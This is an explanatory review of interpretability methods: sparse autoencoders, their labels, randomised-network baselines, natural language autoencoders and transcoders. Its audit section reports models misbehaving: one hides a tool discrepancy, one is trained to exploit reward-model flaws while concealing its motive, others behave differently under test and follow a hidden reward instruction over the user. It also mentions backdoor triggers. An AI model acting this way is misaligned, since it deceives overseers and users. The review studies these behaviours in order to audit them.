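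| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with an added local objective | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Activation-supported decomposition | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The last row is the method Cao and colleagues propose. It trains a sparse dictionary for the activations together with a decomposition of the weights. Each latent helps rebuild the activation and also switches a piece of the weights on or off. The pieces must reproduce the output of their own matrix, so training does not have to pass a signal through all the later layers. On Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces chosen for their effect on one feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces. For VPD, the figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

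VPD's inventors might have tuned it better than Cao and colleagues, who were testing a competitor's method on single matrices. The study's measure of targeting also uses SAE features, so it favours methods that agree with SAEs. But poor tuning is unlikely to explain scores at chance, and on Gemma-2-2B VPD's pieces also tended to be active on the same tokens as each other. For now, the strict method does not work well at this scale.

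The method that does work well, from Cao and colleagues, goes back to activation statistics to narrow down the possible decompositions. This is principled, because the weights alone do not determine which decomposition is right. A commenter on the Apollo post had made the related point that nobody can judge from a classifier's weights whether it is safe without knowing what its two categories are. But a dictionary trained to rebuild activations can inherit the composed latents and unused structure that led people to turn to the weights. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their dictionary is too small to hold a complete lookup table of the training data, but the method's loss does not discourage a partial one.

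## Putting features and activations into words

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have tens of thousands or even millions of latents, and a labeller has to decide what each one represents, such as coffee. Human concepts enter the explanation most directly at this step, because a label can only contain words the labeller knows.

### How a latent gets its label

Researchers run the model on a large collection of text, record how active the latent is on each token, and select the passages where it is most active. A person, or more often a second language model, then writes down what those passages have in common.

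Researchers score the label by giving it to a language model along with other passages, but without the latent's values. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the language model predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. In detection, it identifies the passages on which the latent is active. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as an AUROC, the probability that the language model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

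A good score shows that the label predicts when the latent is active on text like that in the collection. Suppose a latent responds to the letters "coff", and of every 1,000 such tokens in the collection, 990 come from "coffee" and 10 from "coffin". A test with 50 positive examples will contain an average of 0.5 tokens from "coffin", so the label "coffee" will score very well. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) recall in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the OpenAI researchers who first automated the procedure, for neurons in GPT-2, warned that the test cannot distinguish a label that captures what a direction does from one that captures something correlated with it.

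The choice of dataset can completely change a neuron's label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, by reading the sentences that most activated a neuron in its final layer. In one dataset, neuron 221 seemed to encode song titles. In 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset, it seemed to encode historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. A collection of books suggested a third meaning. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

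This can happen even when the neuron is behaving normally. If its value is 9 on song titles and 7 on dates, its top examples will be dates in any collection that has no song titles. The survey adds that BERT's activations for each dataset form their own cluster, so the extreme examples in one cluster may have little in common with those in another. It also reports evidence that some directions keep their meaning across datasets.

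### Coffee and coffins

SAE latents were supposed to be cleaner units than neurons. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined whether they are in Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with more than 30,000 latents. A language model had written the latents' labels.

One latent in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", matched its label. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the closer a word was to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. They found other latents whose labels fit, including one for regret and mourning and one for lists.

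A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to "coff", in "coffin" as well as in "coffee". When the researchers suppressed it, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. The latent's effect on the output therefore matched the inputs that activated it, and only the label was wrong. Similarly, a latent labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

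The labels also distinguished latents poorly. More than 150 latents across the model had labels that mentioned coffee, and three of them had the same label but were active on different words and changed the output in different ways. For the five coffee latents in layer 18, the researchers chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture, and measured all five latents on every list. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists, compared with one expected by chance.

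The researchers picked the study's examples, so it gives no error rate. They reply that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern if anyone wants to use the method where safety depends on it. That is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't show whether "coffin" is a typical failure or a rare one.

### Weak activity and effects on the output

Labels based on the strongest examples can miss most of a latent's activity. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1, the same researchers found a latent that was labelled as being about climate change but was active on 96.67 per cent of all tokens. Treating it as a sign that the model is processing climate change would be wrong on almost every sentence, even if its highest activations occur in texts about the climate. Anthropic acknowledged early on that low activations might contain unrelated meanings.

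Labels written from inputs also leave out the latent's effect on the output, which a description of an algorithm has to include. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a latent that is active on words about cats and, when amplified, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. They built an AI agent that writes and tests separate labels for a latent's inputs and its effect on the output. To pass, an input label must distinguish texts that activate the latent from similar texts that do not. An output label must cover the tokens that become more likely without covering those that become less likely.

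Among the latents with reliable labels for both input and output, the two meanings differed in 70.7 per cent. The latents came from SAEs for the small model Gemma-2-2B, and a language model did much of the judging. A second language model made the same pass-or-fail decision on the output labels in 87.1 per cent of cases.

A latent's effect can reasonably differ from what activates it, because a useful step in a computation should turn one thing into another. But a researcher who labels a box in a diagram "cats" may wrongly assume that later layers receive the information that there is a cat. Those layers may instead receive a push towards affectionate language, which is a different algorithm even if "cats" correctly describes what activates the latent.

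Intervening on the latent could reveal this, but the results can also be hard to interpret. In the coffee study, amplifying a tennis latent slightly changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Tennis appeared only at twice that steering coefficient.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If good labels show that a method has found what a network learned, the method should produce poor labels for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to copies with random weights. Some copies had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others had the models' actual weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that no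 word had a stable representation. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. Smaller models showed a clearer gap, and Anthropic had earlier found that label scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. The scores can therefore sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones, but they did so least well in the model closest in size to those people use.

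A likely reason is that a random transformer still represents its input. It gives the word "coffee" the same starting vector every time, and its random layers pass on much of that vector. An SAE can find a direction for the word, and "the word coffee" accurately labels it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties, while most latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

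So the labels on random networks can be accurate, since they describe structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues allow that the SAE may be faithfully describing the little that a random network does. But the experiment undermines the inference that latents with a high average score capture learned computation. The result may be specific to language, where most words and topics are rare. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

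Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model and randomised the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. The SAEs' settings matched how the data was built, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

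In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features the SAEs found were common ones, because missing a rare feature adds little to the average error. This is a problem for safety work, where the feature of interest may well be rare.

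When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible. Three other designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; in one, only 3 of 3,200 latents closely matched a true feature. Real features are probably not random, independent directions, so these percentages do not apply to language models. But they show that a researcher who looked only at the reconstruction score would not know that a design had missed the features.

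Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions partly frozen at random values, using real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B. One version had fixed random directions in its decoder. Another had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In a third, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

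| Test | Best possible reading of the result | Partly random SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Reconstructs activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated label score | Latents have readable meanings | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | Single latents match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | Latents allow targeted changes | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore turn it substantially towards a real feature. The SAEs with frozen decoders also learned when to switch each latent on, which is what a label score measures. Since an SAE that cannot freely choose its directions gets 0.87 for its labels, a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that the ordinary one chose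 the right directions, though it doesn't follow that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

### Testing against randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for the number, so some were bound to succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes a test that any method could use:

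1. Choose a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the average score of a set of labels.
2. Make B random versions of the network with the same architecture.
3. Apply the whole method to each random network, including the search for an explanation, and compute T again.
4. Count the random networks that do at least as well as the real one, and compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

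If 3 out of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The third step is the important one because it compares an explanation with the one the same method would have found in a network with nothing to explain, rather than with guessing.

The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

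The third experiment tested whether a linear probe on Pythia-160M could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's token embeddings alone gave about 0.45, and random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers clearly beat the random ones, which supports the claim that the layers learn something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

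When a probe fails this test, its accuracy is not evidence of learned computation, but the information it detects can still be present in the model. BERT's early layers do contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the words and survives random layers. The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. Replacing all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while replacing only the layers and keeping the embeddings, as in the geography experiment, tests what the layers add.

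*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating random networks a low bar. A trained network might have a higher average label score than every random one even if many of its labels were wrong in the way that "coffee" was wrong for "coff". The test rules out only one boring explanation for a good score. Still, random networks are easy to make, and neuroscientists have nothing like them. There seems to be no good reason to publish a label score without this comparison.

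### Translating activations into English

Each label describes one latent, so someone still has to work out what several hundred active latents mean together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). The NLA turns a whole activation into a few short paragraphs of English, without using a dictionary of latents, and then reconstructs an approximation of the activation from the text.

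An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the activation h inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go. It writes a text z. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z and produces a vector ĥ as an estimate of h. The training objective is to minimize the squared distance between h and ĥ.

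The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't learn in the same way, because its output consists of discrete words. It uses reinforcement learning instead: it writes several descriptions, and those that lead to better reconstructions earn more reward. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0.75 means that the squared error is a quarter of what it would be if the reconstructor ignored the text and always returned the average. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

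This objective doesn't require readable English. In early runs that started from plain copies of the model, the text sometimes became garbled even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these descriptions before reinforcement learning. They write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". This initial training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style.

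### What the method found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA texts mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such examples.

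In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that the model had computed the answer in advance and used it instead of the tool's result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features affect a particular output, supported this account.

The researchers also tested whether editing a text changed the model's behaviour accordingly. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the NLA text indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended its next line with "mouse" or "house".

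Much of the public interest concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's representation of its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary, reports signs of it on 26 per cent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding. The figure was below 1 per cent in real conversations. Opus 4.6 hardly ever said in its own words that it suspected a test. The NLA measure rose when researchers pushed the model's activations towards test awareness, fell when they pushed the other way, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

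Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they question whether it is a belief. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same manipulations as a belief would. Their reading fits one of Anthropic's results. The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and in both the user was designing evaluations, so the model may only have been representing the topic. The weaker reading is still useful to a safety team, because a model that behaves differently on artificial prompts is a problem whatever it believes. But a researcher who explains the model's behaviour by saying "the model decides that it is in a test" goes beyond the evidence.

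In the last test, an auditing game, an automated auditor had to discover a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had first learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, then learned to act on them while hiding the reason. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

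This is an improvement, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit. It therefore inherited that model's information about the Oxford study, even though the study was not in the NLA's own training texts. When an NLA text named the study, the information may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the model was computing when it put chocolate in an omelette, though an auditor can ignore it.

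### Invented details

NLA texts contain many false statements. In the couplet example, the verbalizer quoted earlier lines that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs got general themes right more often than names or quotations. An NLA might correctly report that a text is about Korean historical records, for example, and then name a source that the text never mentions. True claims were also more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic reads NLA texts for repeated themes. It also checks important findings by other means.

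In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They split each NLA text into claims and had a language model check these against the passage up to the point where the activation came from. Between 76 and 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a language model that saw only the NLA text picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

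In one example, the source passage explained that Jonn Hart was a stage name and gave the singer's real name. The NLA text correctly conveyed that the passage was about to finish giving somebody's real name, but it gave several different invented names. Such a text is useless as a record of facts, but it still considerably narrows down what the activation could be.

The 76 to 93 per cent figure probably overstates how often the texts are wrong about the model. The checker had only the source passage, and a model can represent things that are not in it. For example, the word "rabbit" had not yet appeared at the end of the couplet's first line, so the checker would count a claim that the model planned to use it as unsupported, although the editing experiment suggests the claim was true. This reasoning does not apply to invented quotations.

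Studies disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training. Lek and colleagues reran the procedure on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. They reported correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90, but used an index that counts badly written passages as well as unsupported claims. The texts also became better at distinguishing very similar passages over the same period. Earlier work that Lek and colleagues cite found that NLAs with different starting texts can reach similar reconstruction scores even though some give much less plausible explanations than others.

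The reward helps to explain this. As the LessWrong post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* points out, the verbalizer is penalized for a false claim only if the claim makes the reconstruction worse. When Anthropic's researchers deleted claims from NLA texts, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those on a related subject did more damage than removing unrelated ones. For example, a claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still points the reconstructor towards that dynasty.

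Some true statements about an activation don't reduce the reconstruction error. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The text "it is horizontal" rules out the last two, but the average of the remaining two is zero, just like the average of all four. If the reconstructor's guess must also have length one, its expected squared error is therefore 2 in every direction, with or without the text.

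Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. Now "horizontal" helps, because it rules out vertical candidates that the noisy copy alone would leave open. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. It still rewards whatever predicts the activation, so the basic problem remains.

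### Information in a human vocabulary

For Šekrst and Geld, the basic problem is that identifying an activation differs from describing it. Suppose a verbalizer described every passage about dogs as being about baking, and vice versa. The reconstructor could learn the swap, and the score would be just as good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it doesn't rule out a swap like dogs for baking, which translation would preserve.

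There is no sign that NLAs do this. Both parts begin as copies of a model that already connects the word "dog" with dogs, so an accurate description is also the easiest to learn. The steering results are also evidence that the descriptions have meaning. In one experiment, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector might work like an extra line in the prompt. That would show a causal connection, but not that the original state was a belief about rewards. The effect was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Claude's public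 interface.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the verbalizer only restates the text around the activation. It used twelve models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The NLAs had been made for the original models, not these versions, but still named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. Repeating the text could not have produced this result, though the verbalizer might have inferred the word from the hints.

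*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied an NLA to the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model. Taking the difference should remove much of what both models represent about the text and leave what the extra training added. The NLA recovered the secret word for most of the models. Together with the language-switching case, this result makes it hard to argue that NLA texts are only plausible stories.

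But a verbalizer can achieve this kind of success without information from the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined earlier methods that turn activations into text and found that a system with no access to the model's internals could do well on a common test. It also found that descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge rather than the target model's. An NLA's verbalizer shares most of its knowledge with its target, so it is harder to tell which model's knowledge a description reflects.

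The critics' complaint about projection applies more literally to NLAs than to SAEs. With an SAE, people can notice that a latent has no good label. A verbalizer always produces fluent English, in a style learned from another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking. If an activation represents something with no short English description, the verbalizer can omit it or describe the nearest thing that has one, and either way the reader can't tell that anything is missing. The Claude NLAs miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, and nobody knows how much of that can't be put into words and how much is badly described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a planted backdoor could not verbalise its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

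They also say that an NLA describes what one activation encodes, not what algorithm the model runs. In the rigged-tool case, the NLA texts mentioned an answer the model had already worked out. The researchers had to go back to a graph of sparse features to check how that number reached the output.

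## Readable replacement models that compute something else

Anthropic's researchers checked the rigged-tool result with a graph from *circuit tracing*, a method for following features through a model to an output. The method requires a second, more readable model that stands in for parts of the original. The graph describes this *replacement model*, which may reach the same answers as the original by different steps.

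Circuits are hard to trace with SAEs because a multilayer perceptron (MLP) lies between the latents of one layer and those of the next. One latent usually involves many of the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on later latents depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used *transcoders* to get around this. A transcoder has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty like an SAE's, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives.

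Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, admits underrating this change. Olah thinks a poor SAE makes a computation hard to understand but doesn't mislead anyone. That seems too favorable a view of SAEs, because they can learn composed latents. A transcoder can have readable latents and a small error on its training data while using a different mechanism from the layer it replaces.

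### What an attribution graph describes

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their replacement models from *cross-layer transcoders*. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ, written ŷ_ℓ, therefore adds up contributions from latents in every layer so far. If f_1 lists the strengths of the latents that read from layer 1, and W_(1→ℓ) holds the directions they write to layer ℓ, then

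ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) f_1 + W_(2→ℓ) f_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) f_ℓ

In one study, the largest replacement trained for the MLPs of an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. With all its MLPs replaced, the model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

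Since that is a large gap, the researchers make a closer copy, the *local replacement model*, for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original model's run and add the transcoder's errors back as constants, so the local model's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly. This match is no evidence that the latents are right, because it would occur with any transcoder. Even if the transcoder always output zero, the constants would supply everything the MLPs had computed.

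An *attribution graph* is a graph of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error constants and the possible outputs. The edge between two latents is the first one's direct effect on the second one's input. With attention and normalisation fixed, this effect is the first latent's strength times a fixed weight, so a latent with strength 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents that promote D, A or G in the right position.

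A full graph can have millions of edges. The researchers remove the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. They then group similar latents by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the interesting parts. This diagram often omits latents that are necessary but "boring", such as those that detect a maths problem. The researchers did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagram explains. The critics' description of interpretability as a projection onto human concepts fits this step well, although the researchers are open about what they do.

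The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a latent that is active on text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another example, a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error constants, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

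Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the mechanisms agree by changing values inside the models. They switched off latents on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the influence the graphs implied. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

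Some successful interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. If a graph has a direct edge from latent A to latent B, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the edge and the experiment rest on the same linear calculation. Testing whether the change in B then affects C as the graph predicts is more informative.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong even on a single layer. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

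|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each number is usually zero and otherwise lies at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the two neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training examples identical, each with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that recognises this repeated point, p, and writes the whole answer for it:

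p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original network has no such unit and treats p like any other input. The transcoder also adjusted its latents for the first three numbers so that they stayed off when p appeared.

A simplified version for inputs without negative numbers shows the difference. One latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1). Another computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and writes only to the first place, and matching latents do the same for the second and third places.

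| First three inputs | Original network | Memorising transcoder | Its active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

A faithful transcoder needs three active latents for the repeated point, so the sparsity penalty favours the transcoder that memorises it. Inputs like the one in the last row are rare in sparse data, so errors on them add little to the training loss.

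A transcoder memorises in this way only if its training data contains a repeated point and its training rewards sparsity. Neither condition is unusual. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward, their product determined how much memorisation occurred. A latent for a repeated passage would be correct if the original model had memorised the passage too, so researchers cannot simply delete every latent that looks like this one.

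Olah tried to fix the problem by comparing Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1 at the repeated point p, the original's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but the simplified transcoder's becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The original's Jacobian over these three places has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. The cosine similarity of the two tables is 0.58, even though the outputs at p are identical.

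Computing whole Jacobians during training would take too much compute, so Olah penalised the difference between the two Jacobians' effects on random vectors. This removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three numbers were still slightly wrong. A transcoder might also match the Jacobian spuriously by learning barely active latents with large weights, which change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model anyway, because superposition should add small effects to the Jacobian that are unrelated to the active features. Olah presents this work as preliminary, but it is hard to dispute that the example shows a replacement model can compute something different from the original.

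### Shortcuts across layers

Olah also gives a reason for optimism. A transcoder must predict the original model's activations after every layer, so its mechanism can differ from the model's only within a single layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must hold the same contents in memory after every step probably use the same algorithm. The absolute-value example is compatible with this argument because that network has only one layer.

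The argument is much weaker for cross-layer transcoders. They also have to match the output of every layer, but a latent that reads from layer 1 can write directly to layer 20. In the sorting example, a program could get every memory state right by computing each one directly from the original list, skipping the steps that turn one state into the next.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know the true circuit. The first layer has four neurons:

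e₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), e₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), e₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), e₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e₁ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, e₁ and e₂ are both 0. The second layer computes ReLU(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Per-layer transcoders, which write only to the layer they read from, reproduced the activations perfectly and found the second step. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced the activations perfectly, but it had no active latents in the second layer. Its first layer worked as a lookup table in which four latents, one for each input that makes the expression true, wrote the final answer directly, and four others handled cases where an XOR was false. Cutting the connection between the layers of the original model destroys the answer, but the transcoder's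 circuit implies that the connection does nothing.

A similar shortcut is easy to write by hand. The latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three more latents with different signs cover the remaining inputs for which the answer is true, and the sum of all four is right on all 16 inputs. But the shortcut makes an extrapolation error that no test on true-or-false inputs could reveal. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

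The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it charges for active latents and hardly at all for the number of layers they write to. In Ameisen and colleagues' loss, a latent with strength f costs

λ tanh(c · f · ‖W‖)

where W joins all its output directions into one long vector. A latent that writes a direction of length 1 to each of nine layers has ‖W‖ = √9 = 3. Nine separate latents would incur nine penalties, while this one incurs a single penalty on three times the length, and tanh never exceeds 1. In a TopK design, which limits only how many latents are active, the extra outputs are free. A lookup table may need a huge dictionary, but the penalty doesn't count latents that are off.

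The evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had fairly even numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but from all depths in per-layer graphs.

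The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a memorised phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph contained latents for forms of "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb latents changed the prediction to "selling", and doing so had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these latents and suggested pure memorisation. The effect on the invented licence makes it likely that the model uses something about verbs that the cross-layer graph omits, although nobody knows the true circuit and the extra structure could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

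Ameisen and colleagues had noticed this danger. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. They accepted this omission because models often repeat a feature in layer after layer to keep it from being drowned out, and merging the copies makes the graph much easier to read. Merging reduced the average path length for that prompt from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But skipping a real intermediate step also shortens the graph, so we can't use its length to tell whether a merger is useful or false.

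One possible remedy is to penalise each layer's output direction separately, which would remove the square-root discount. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to how activity spread across layers. Another possible remedy is to let latents write only to the next few layers.

### What transcoders learn from real layers

Per-layer transcoders avoid shortcuts across layers, but they still have to break each layer into the right parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 of these transcoders and found that many latents were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the later layers of Gemma models, these copies made up a minority of the dictionary but more than half of all latent activity.

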